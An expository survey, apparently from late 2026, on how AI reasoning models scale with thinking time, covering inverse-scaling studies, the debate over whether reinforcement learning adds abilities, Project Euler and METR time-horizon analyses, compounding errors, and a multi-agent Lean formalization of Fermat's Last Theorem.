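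Contest problems also require less accumulated progress than research does. A workable strategy for each of these problems fits into 25 words. An open problem may need several discoveries that each depend on the one before, in which case restarting would lose much more. Even the longest attempts used only 1.6 million tokens, near the bottom of the estimated range for an average result in OpenAI's October release. Hasan and colleagues describe their formula as a tool for prediction and do not claim that it shows how a model reasons internally.

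### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

The experiment could not have shown that longer reasoning does harm, because an attempt still counted as solved if the model had a correct proof at the end of the second block and spoiled it in the third. Studies that score only the final answer have found that models do spoil correct work.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Each time a model produced the marker that ends its thinking, the researchers replaced it with the word "Wait". In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain of thought grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens.

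Their explanation is that extra thinking spreads a model's answers out. If a dart player's aim is off by a distance d, throws that land close together all miss. A wider scatter puts some of them on the target, but if the scatter is too wide, most of them miss. In their simplified version, the average score is proportional to v^(−1/2) × exp(−d²/2v), where v is the combined variance of the answers and the target. The score rises until v = d², then falls. Consistent with this explanation, the models' answers became more varied as they thought for longer.

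They call the early gains an illusion, which goes a bit far, because a model that is right more often is more useful even if it isn't reasoning better. They advised dividing the same number of tokens among independent attempts and taking a majority vote, which raised accuracy by up to 22% at 16,000 tokens. These results come from small models that the researchers forced to continue past the point where they would have stopped.

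Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested larger models on tasks designed to bring out the harm from longer reasoning. "Inverse scaling" here means that results get worse as the model gets more thinking time. One task tells the model that it has an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits it has. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, because it kept trying to use the irrelevant numbers. When the task was to predict students' grades, longer reasoning led several models away from sensible guesses toward factors that don't matter, though giving them a few worked examples mostly fixed this.

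These researchers varied the thinking time in two ways. They told the model how much to think, and they separately let it answer each question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70% to 30%, the most dramatic result, appeared only with the second method. Length may not have caused that fall, because a question that confuses a model may make it both write more and answer wrongly. The decline of Claude Opus 4 is better evidence because it appeared with both methods. On logic puzzles, some models that did worse in their longer answers did better when told to think more. On ordinary arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did no harm.

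A model can also lose a correct answer it has already reached. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) took small models that reason about images and made them give an answer after every reasoning step. Stopping each model at its first correct answer, which would require the answer key, would have raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average. Some of those early answers must have been lucky guesses, but luck can't explain all of the losses, because the models lost correct answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier.

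The olympiad experiment counted results as if someone with an answer key had stopped the model at its first success. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can do this job. In work that is harder to check, a model may reach the right answer, keep reasoning and abandon it.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) may explain why earlier work got in Muse's way. It compared independent attempts with chains in which the model saw its previous answers and tried again. The independent attempts did better in both mathematics and programming. The chains did worse mainly because the model saw its earlier answers, not because the input was longer. Up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant computer code placed before the question did no harm. With their earlier answers in view, the models thought much less on later tries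 and often repeated themselves. On one problem whose answer is 735, a model answered 147 on its seventh try and again, with nearly the same argument, on its eighth.

Those chains passed on answers but mostly dropped the reasoning behind them, so they are a harsher test than one continuous attempt. The result may not hold for other kinds of chain or for every model. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares one long reasoning attempt with eight short ones on three programming tests, and neither approach did consistently better.

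More thinking usually helps the strongest models of late 2026. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis on the scale of a large company, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 32.6 at its lowest reasoning setting to 59.5 at its highest, and GPT-6 Astra rose from 33.3 to 51.8. But *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that, on a test of command-line work, all eight models failed some tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. Chance differences between runs could explain some of these failures.

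More thinking barely helps on some tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests whether models can find the right details in images. Spending nearly a hundred times as much per question raised GPT-5.5's score only from 2.4% to 10.6%. The models failed to see the details they needed, and more reasoning didn't fix that.

How well a model uses its thinking time seems to depend on its training. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

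### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a program can check. There is a dispute about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to find solutions it could already have produced. In the discovery formula, this is the question of whether training can raise α from almost zero or only from a value that was already useful.

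Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

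A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 15.5%, but with 256 attempts it almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second. Now suppose training raises its chance on the first problem to 80% and lowers its chance on the second to zero. The single-attempt average rises to 40%, but the model can now solve only the first problem, however many attempts it gets.

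The researchers read the chains of thought for 25 problems that a base model rarely got right and found at least one valid argument on 24 of them, so the base models' successes weren't just lucky guesses. They also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions with reasonable probability. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output, did add new ways of reasoning.

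The best-known reply is ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. It uses more training steps and a wide variety of tasks, and periodically resets the reference model, the earlier copy that keeps the trained model from drifting too far. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), prolonged training can extend what a model can solve, mainly in areas where the base model does badly. Yue's group had worked mostly on mathematics and programming, where base models already do well, so both findings could be right.

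*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training, describes a check on 30 problems with 64 attempts at each. The base model solved 20 and the trained model 19, and the trained model solved none of the ten that the base model had missed. The team then cancelled a longer training run, which was a sensible way to save money, but they never tested the prolonged recipe as a result.

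In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while training a 7-billion-parameter model and found gains that were not visible in the overall scores. The model learned early in training to solve some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

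The researchers blame the choice of training problems. During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model's chance of success on each attempt is probably around one in eight, so the probability that 256 attempts would all fail is (7/8)^256, which is practically zero. More training on such a problem can't extend the range of problems the model can solve, though it can make its solutions less varied. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model solved more of the difficult test problems within 256 attempts than the base model did.

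Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Training on the common digits made the network more reliable at what it already did well. Training on the rare digits extended its abilities at first, but eventually the network began to forget the common ones. Their experiments with language models showed the same trade-off between hard and easy problems.

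Studies of the models' internals also reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features connected with reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. The two results are compatible, because a model could gain new features elsewhere while its representation of arithmetic errors stayed the same.

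The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so in principle it could produce any solution. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it will fail all of 256 attempts about 77% of the time. If training then raises the rate to one in twenty, one researcher can report a new ability while another says the model already had it.

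For someone who pays for thinking time, how much training raises a model's success rate matters more than whether it adds a new ability in the strict sense. If a model needs 200,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds once in a million attempts, a solution takes 200 billion tokens on average. At one success in ten, it takes 2 million. Training that made this difference would turn an impractical search into an afternoon's work. Nobody outside the laboratories can check how much of the mathematics of 2026 came about this way, because the test requires the base model, and the companies behind the strongest models haven't released theirs.

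## Project Euler: how cost and failure grow with difficulty

Contest problems are written for people who have an hour or two, so olympiad experiments don't show how much more thinking a model needs when a problem takes people much longer. According to Holmes and Schmitt, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers guessed at a September 2025 workshop on the mechanization of mathematics that an AI system's search time for a "nice" proof grows much faster than a mathematician's as the proof gets longer. If he is right, a machine could be much faster than a mathematician on short proofs and still fall far behind on long ones.

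The reasoning behind this is that people are better than machines at pruning the search. Suppose a proof is a string of 10 symbols from an alphabet of 10, which gives ten billion candidates. A mathematician who can rule out most of them at a glance might check only 10³, while a machine with weaker judgment checks 10⁶. For a proof twice as long, the mathematician checks 10⁶ and the machine 10¹². In both cases the machine's number is the square of the mathematician's. If the machine is a million times faster per candidate, it finishes the first proof much sooner, takes as long as the mathematician on the second, and is slower on anything longer.

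Holmes and Schmitt wrote this relationship as

t_machine = a · t_human^b

Here a is a small number that reflects the machine's raw speed, and b describes how its effort grows with difficulty. In the example, b is 2. Gowers hypothesizes that b is greater than 1. If b is less than 1, the machine's relative advantage grows as problems get harder.

### Fifty problems and 3,840 attempts

Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that people solve using both insight and programming. Each answer is a single number, and the site records how long after publication each user first submitted it. Holmes and Schmitt studied 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026, using 3,840 attempts by 26 model configurations that MathArena had collected. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, sometimes working as an agent. People may start a problem days after it appears,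 so they measured human difficulty by the geometric mean of the five fastest times. For models, they used the number of tokens per solution, including tokens from failed attempts.

Of the 25 configurations they could use, 20 had b below 1, including the strongest models:

| Model | b | 90% interval for b | Growth in tokens when human time grows tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 0.36 to 0.60 | 2.9 times |
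| GPT-5.4 | 0.644 | 0.49 to 0.80 | 4.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.722 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 5.3 times |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.813 | 0.61 to 1.03 | 6.5 times |

The fitted line for GPT-5.4 gives roughly 60,000 tokens for a problem that takes the fastest people an hour, and 260,000 for one that takes them ten. An hour of a person's thinking is about 12,000 tokens by the inner-speech conversion, so the model uses about five times as many tokens as a person on the shorter problem, but only about twice as many on the longer one. The line accounts for only about half of the variation in token use, and individual problems fall far from it.

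On this test, then, the hypothesis was wrong. But there are several reasons to doubt that the result extends to research.

Most importantly, a problem entered a model's fit only if the model solved it at least half the time. Otherwise a single lucky success among many failures would have dominated the numbers. This rule removed only 3 of the 50 problems for GPT-5.4, but those were hard for the model. Lowering the threshold to a quarter raised GPT-5.4's b from 0.644 to 0.752, and raising it to three quarters reduced b to 0.510. At all three thresholds b stayed below 1, but it moved towards 1 as the fit included harder problems. Problems that a model never solves can't enter the fit at any threshold, because their cost per solution is infinite.

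Comparing total solving times also favors models because they code quickly. In Holmes and Schmitt's example, a person thinks for 30 minutes and then spends two hours writing and debugging code, while a model thinks for 45 minutes and codes for 15. The model finishes in less than half the time, even though it takes longer on the mathematics. A research proof may involve no coding, in which case the model would not have this advantage.

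Unnecessary checking on easy problems could also lower b. Suppose a model adds 10,000 tokens of checking to every problem. A problem that needs 2,000 tokens then takes 12,000, and one that needs 200,000 takes 210,000. The harder problem needs 100 times as many tokens as the easier one, but the measured ratio is only 17.5.

All five configurations with b above 1 were agent setups, which break a problem into parts, retry and in some cases get feedback on whether an answer is right. One of them, built on Grok 4, had a b of 1.53, so a problem that takes people ten times as long would take about 34 times as many tokens. These estimates are shaky, since no agent setup covered more than 24 problems and some other agent setups had b below 1. Still, most of the long mathematical runs of 2026 used agents, so the agent results are the closest match to those runs, and they include the results most favorable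 to Gowers.

### How small risks compound

A model that uses few tokens when it succeeds may still fail most of the time on long problems. Suppose that in each hour's worth of work it has a 10% chance of making a mistake that it never repairs. On a ten-hour problem it has to get through all ten hours:

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

So 90% reliability at one hour becomes 35% at ten. More generally, if p is the chance of getting through one hour's worth of work, the chance of completing a t-hour task is p^t. This is exponential decay, so the model has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In this example, the half-life is ln(0.5)/ln(0.9), or 6.6 hours. The hours are how long the task takes a person, not the model.

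Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this curve describes METR's results roughly as well as METR's own formula. METR had run AI agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software, and timed people on the same kind of work. From the results it estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If the risk is constant, the time horizon is simply the half-life, and the horizons for other success rates follow from it:

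horizon at success rate s = half-life × ln(s)/ln(0.5)

The predicted horizon at an 80% success rate is 0.32 times the horizon at 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which is close given how noisy the data are. At a 99% success rate, the predicted horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. Ord took the good fit as a sign that long tasks are chains of subtasks that all have to succeed, and that the agents of the time were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

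Holmes and Schmitt tried the same curve on Project Euler. They sorted the problems into six groups by human time and plotted the logarithm of the success rate, which should fall along a straight line. For half of the 22 configurations they tested, the line accounted for at least 92% of the variation between groups. For GPT-5.4 it accounted for 99%, with a half-life of 4.07 hours. These fits are impressive, but each relies on at most six points, because groups with no successes had to be left out. For GPT-5.1 the figure was only 47%. Project Euler problems also tend to depend on one good idea, after which little can go wrong, so the curve may fit for some reason other than a long chain of risky steps.

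If success falls exponentially as problems get longer, b must eventually rise above 1. Tokens per solution equal the average tokens per attempt divided by the success rate. With GPT-5.4's half-life, a ten-hour problem would take between five and six attempts per solution on average, and a forty-hour problem about 900. This exponential growth eventually overtakes any power law. It hardly shows in the fitted values of b because the researchers kept only problems with a success rate of at least 50%, which take at most two attempts per solution on average. So Gowers could still be right about longer problems, though more because of unreliability than slow search.

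### Time horizons in 2026

METR's method fits an S-shaped curve to success rates against the logarithm of the time humans take. Holmes and Schmitt applied it to Project Euler and found time horizons of 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4, 3.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro as of April 2026. A year earlier, the longest horizon was about five minutes, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A line fitted to the record-setting models gives a doubling every 75 days, but it is fitted to only seven points, and only three or four of the 50 problems were longer than the top horizons.

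Opus 4.6 did much better on METR's own software tasks, where *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Seven weeks earlier, Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026, and she already thought that much too low. Some of the gap between 12 hours and the 3.4 hours on Project Euler comes from the subject, but a good deal may come from the choice of people whose times set the human baseline. METR pays professionals who are new to each task, while Holmes and Schmitt used the five fastest solvers on a site for enthusiasts. With the twenty fastest, Opus's Project Euler horizon becomes 8.4 hours, and with the fifty fastest it becomes 37.5 hours.

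The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that he doesn't much like human time as a measure of difficulty. A professional mathematician might take longer on an olympiad problem than a student, because the professional would fiddle around with it and lack the motivation of a contest.

The time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how hard a task is. A common misunderstanding is that a 12-hour horizon means an agent can work alone for 12 hours, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. It considers a long task to be something like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. By that definition,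 a huge search over separate candidates isn't a long task, however many hours it takes.

Long tasks are hard to measure. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, so the rate of progress is more reliable than any particular number of hours.

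Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes are about as hard for the systems as tasks taking humans 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

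When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of evaluations in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The models were weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR had them design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

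### Whether the risk stays constant

Ord has since changed his mind about the half-life. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes a new analysis of METR's data that lets the risk of failure rise or fall over the course of a task. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

0.5^((t/h)^k)

With k = 1 this is the half-life curve, and with k below 1 the risk is highest at the start and then declines. Every model had k below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had about 0.37. Newer models had a lower risk at every stage, but k barely changed over the years.

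The chance of success at the horizon is 50% whatever k is, so the difference shows up on much shorter and much longer tasks:

| | Task a tenth as long as the horizon | Twice as long | Ten times as long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant risk (k = 1) | 93% | 25% | 0.1% |
| AI agents (k = 0.6) | 84% | 35% | 6% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 74% | 41% | 20% |

If the risk of failure stays constant, success at ten times the horizon is almost impossible. If k is 0.6, a team that can recognize a correct result could reasonably run a few dozen attempts at a task that long. A person with the same horizon would still do better on the longest tasks, which fits the idea that people are better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes.

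Ord had pointed out in 2025 that this isn't the only explanation. Suppose half of a group of people have a 50% risk of failing in each hour and the other half have a 5% risk. The average risk in the first hour is 27.5%. By the fifth hour most of the first half have failed, and the average risk among those still going is about 8%, although nobody has improved. Mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect, which could also explain why the AI agents' risk falls.

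The post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests that a chain of risky steps may be the wrong model. It treats each attempt as a game between the model and the task, with task length as a difficulty rating, like an Elo rating in chess. In the simplest version, a model with horizon h has an h/(h + t) chance of completing a task of length t, which gives 33% at twice the horizon and 9% at ten times. These rates are close to those for k = 0.6, so we can't tell from success rates alone whether models fail because mistakes accumulate or because longer tasks tend to need something the models lack.

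METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all its failures were random mistakes, most of these tasks would have had mixed results. GPT-5 evidently lacked some skill or idea needed for the tasks it always failed, so another attempt of the same kind would probably have failed too.

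### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To study the risky steps on their own, researchers need a task that requires no ideas. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

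They begin with the same arithmetic as Ord, but count steps instead of hours. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. This improvement would look trivial on a test of single steps, which is the illusion in the title. Progress on long tasks can be rapid even while progress on short ones is slowing.

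The accuracy of real models fell as the task went on. When they had to answer without a chain of thought, nearly all got the first step right, but even the best model in the main comparison, which had 32 billion parameters, was less than 50% likely to still be correct by the fifteenth turn. One cause was the growing length of the record, and the other was the errors in it. When the researchers made more of the earlier answers wrong, the model was wrong more often at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Because the models are trained to continue text, a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Larger models coped better with long records but were just as prone to self-conditioning.

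Reasoning models did not have this problem. Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in the record, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Deleting each turn's reasoning before the next may also have helped, since the models worked on each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

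Reasoning also let models complete longer chains of steps in one turn. Without it, even the largest models failed to add more than about six numbers. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If the steps were independent, the accuracy per step would be about 99.8% for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5, so a difference that few ordinary tests could detect would make the chain eighteen times longer. Majority voting among parallel attempts helped very little.

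A proof differs from the addition task, which any agent could do with a one-line program. That task gave credit only for a run without errors, so a single slip ruined the total, whereas a model doing mathematics can go back and correct a mistake.

### Checking and backtracking

The usual reply to the argument from compounding errors is that it applies only to uncorrected mistakes. If a model notices and fixes nine mistakes in ten, the risk in the earlier example falls from 10% to 1% per hour, the chance of completing a ten-hour task rises from 35% to 90%, and the half-life grows from under 7 hours to 69. With this kind of self-correction, the chance of success still falls exponentially as tasks get longer, but more slowly.

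Confining each mistake to the part of the work where it happened does much more. Take a task made of one-hour parts, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the model can check each part reliably and redo it when it is wrong, a part takes 1/0.9 hours on average, and the total grows in proportion to the length of the task. If it finds out only at the end that something is wrong, and has to start again, the expected time is the length of the task divided by 0.9 raised to that length:

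| Length of task | Checking after every hour | Checking only at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 hours | 11 hours | 29 hours |
| 100 hours | 111 hours | about 3.8 million hours |

This is why a proof checker such as Lean can help so much with long proofs. A model that has to check its own work gains less, because it can approve a faulty argument, as Muse Spark 1.2 often did in the olympiad experiment. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models that weren't using a chain of thought to verify their answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning. The work also has to divide into parts that the model can keep track of, and long records lose information.

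The Project Euler data offer some support for this reply. An agent setup raised GPT-5's horizon from 0.56 to 1.44 hours, and another raised Grok 4 Fast's from 0.32 to 1.73 hours. Holmes and Schmitt caution that the setups also differed in tools and number of attempts, so it isn't clear that checking caused the gains.

A model can check that a step is correct, but this doesn't show that the step leads anywhere. When Gowers returned to the subject in August 2026, he thought AI systems were weak mainly at judging which steps are worth pursuing. His *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) calls OpenAI's latest results "extraordinarily impressive", but suggests that models do best when the right method is to try many fairly familiar ideas until one works. He thought people were still better at digging deeper into a problem until the solution becomes clear. He noted that nearly all of the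 most famous successes up to then had been examples or counterexamples. That pattern no longer holds, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months later, but his point about pruning doesn't depend on it.

He thinks the models lack a sense of whether an approach is making progress. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* summarizes his two reasons why training may not teach it. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models rarely see which directions mathematicians gave up and why. And a system fast enough to try everything gains little from learning what to skip. He suggests penalizing models during training for exploring too many dead ends. He would accept as success a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method he had never thought of trying.

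His experience with GPT-5.6 Pro illustrates the trouble. It often reported that it had reduced a problem to a narrower one without solving it, which he found promising "until it has happened five times" without visible progress. Lean could confirm that all five reductions were valid, but that wouldn't show whether a sixth was worth attempting.

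## Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days: working beyond the context window

Long runs also exceed the context window. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from 2026, has a context window of 1 million tokens, according to FullStack's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Here*. In August 2026, Anthropic used a model about as capable as Fable 5.1 to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The run produced about 6 billion tokens, enough to fill a window of that size 6,000 times.

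A model's accuracy can fall well before its context window is full. In 2025, *Context Rot*, a study by the AI database company Chroma, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks such as finding a sentence or copying a list of words. Those models are now old, and length may not be the main problem when a model reasons. Gu and colleagues found that a model's own earlier answers hurt its performance, while 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did not.

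### Ways past the limit

Compaction is the simplest remedy, but the model has to choose what to keep before it is clear what later steps will need. A summary might record that an approach failed but leave out why. If a later lemma removes the obstacle, nothing in the summary will show that the approach is worth another try.

Losses also add up when a model summarizes its summaries. If each compaction has a 99% chance of preserving some detail, the chance that the detail survives 200 compactions is 0.99^200, or 13%. FormaTheoria, an AI system for formalizing mathematics, went through hundreds of compactions in one 9.17-day run, according to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. The system also kept a map of the proof outside the context window, where it recorded failed paths to avoid trying them again.

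Notes in files don't shrink like this, but they help only if the model wrote down the right things and later looks them up. Developers can also start a fresh session that reads the notes. It begins with an almost empty context window and without the old mistakes, but it loses any half-formed ideas that weren't written down. The olympiad experiment suggests that this loss can be small, since most of the models used a sketch of the proof just as well in a fresh attempt as after 600,000 tokens of failed work.

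A model can also learn to cope with interruptions. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model to reason in chunks of fixed size. After each chunk, the program deletes everything except the question and the last short part of the chunk. Because the training rewards correct final answers, the model learns to put what it needs into the text that remains.

*Recursive Language Models* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, instead stores a long input as data outside the context window. The model writes code to search the input and can call another copy of itself to read a part. Nothing gets deleted, but the copies can all miss a connection between two distant passages.

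### Dividing up the proof

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In outline, a solution would give an elliptic curve with strange properties. Wiles's methods link this curve to a modular form, and by a theorem of Kenneth Ribet there would also be a modular form of a type that doesn't exist.

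Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, including the steps mathematicians skip and the earlier results they cite. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, with funding until 2029.

Anthropic reports that its first attempts failed. The agents had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform Anthropic used next, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

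The platform is called Prove2Me, and it stores a proof as a graph of statements. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain the method with a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. A cube in n dimensions has 2^n corners. If we pick more than half of them, some picked corner has at least √n picked neighbors. Huang's proof uses a matrix with a row and a column for every corner, and needs three lemmas about its eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space:

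- Half of the 2^n eigenvalues equal √n, and the other half equal −√n.
- If we keep the rows and columns of only m corners, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least as large as eigenvalue number 2^n − m + 1 of the full one, counting down from the largest.
- Some picked corner has at least as many picked neighbors as the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix.

If we pick one more than half of the corners, then m = 2^(n−1) + 1. The second lemma then refers to eigenvalue number 2^(n−1), which is the last one equal to √n, so the theorem follows.

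An agent can submit this argument before anyone has proved the lemmas. Lean checks that the theorem follows from them, and each lemma becomes a separate problem on the platform. An agent working on the second lemma only has to load its statement and definitions, and doesn't need to know what the lemma is for. Nobody can edit a statement once it is posted, so a proof of it will still be valid a week later.

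Alternatively, many agents could edit one set of files. Chen and colleagues explain that this scales badly because the agents interfere with one another and a change to one lemma forces Lean to recompile whatever depends on it.

In the Fermat run, which began on August 7, dozens of agents worked from such a graph. Each entry held a formal statement, a plain-language description that other agents could search, and a proof once Lean had accepted one. An agent could see which statements were still open and choose one without knowing the project's history. People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally set priorities with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority."

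The final proof used 29,511 theorems, so the run took about 200,000 tokens per theorem, including planning and review. That happens to be the size of one block in the olympiad experiment. The work for an average theorem fits easily into a window of 1 million tokens, even though the whole project was thousands of times too large for it.

The agents also had a good deal of mathematics in their weights. They recalled papers from memory, sometimes wrongly, and could often repair the mistake. In one case from Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, an agent needed to know how many objects of a certain kind exist and first recalled that there was one. But a formula requires the reciprocals of certain whole numbers, one for each object, to add up to 5/12, which no single reciprocal can do. The agent worked out that there were two objects, which fits because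 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. Claude chose most of the excerpts in the timeline itself, and Anthropic did not independently verify their mathematics, so they are better evidence of what the agents could do than of how often they did it.

The eleven-day run saved many years of waiting, but it used 6 billion tokens. That amounts to 250 years of one person's thinking, by the inner-speech conversion of 24 million tokens a year. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* prices the tokens at $300,000, based on what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.1. By comparison, Buzzard's grant was £1 million for five years.

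### How Lean kept errors from spreading

With so many theorems, even a tiny risk of error in each would normally make an error somewhere in the whole proof likely. If each proof had a 99.99% chance of being right and none were checked, the chance that all 29,511 were right would be 0.9999^29511, or about 5%. Lean checked each proof as it came in, so when one was faulty, the agent had to try again, but the rest of the graph was unaffected.

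Lean keeps false lemmas out of the finished proof, but agents can still waste days trying to prove one, and any argument that relies on it needs a new plan. So other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it.

The reviewers also made mistakes. On the last evening, an agent found that it had approved a false lemma. It had assumed that if two maps become equal when multiplied by r, they were equal to begin with. The same assumption fails on a clock, where doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. After another agent objected, the first reworked its argument, agreed, and decided to post a correction. That morning, a different false lemma had passed one review before a second reviewer found a counterexample by computing a case that the first reviewer had settled by argument alone.

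Prove2Me compiles each proof separately, assuming the lemmas it depends on are correct. After the last statement was proved on August 17, the team therefore recompiled everything outside the platform and then built it as a single project. An independent version of Lean's core accepted every declaration, and another tool confirmed that the theorem proved was the intended one. The independent check was a sensible precaution, because Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, now fixed, that let Lean accept an invalid proof.

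### Bad estimates and duplicated code

The agents were poor at judging how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an argument by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening. One agent also underestimated a lemma, expecting it to take days until another noticed that it depended on Ribet's theorem, for which the plan allowed months. They finished Ribet's theorem on the last day.

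On the tenth day, an agent took over a step estimated to take "weeks" and completed it in two hours and sixteen minutes. It explained afterwards that a proof it had written two days earlier already contained most of the hard part "in disguise". So the agents did sometimes build on earlier findings in ways that weren't in the plan.

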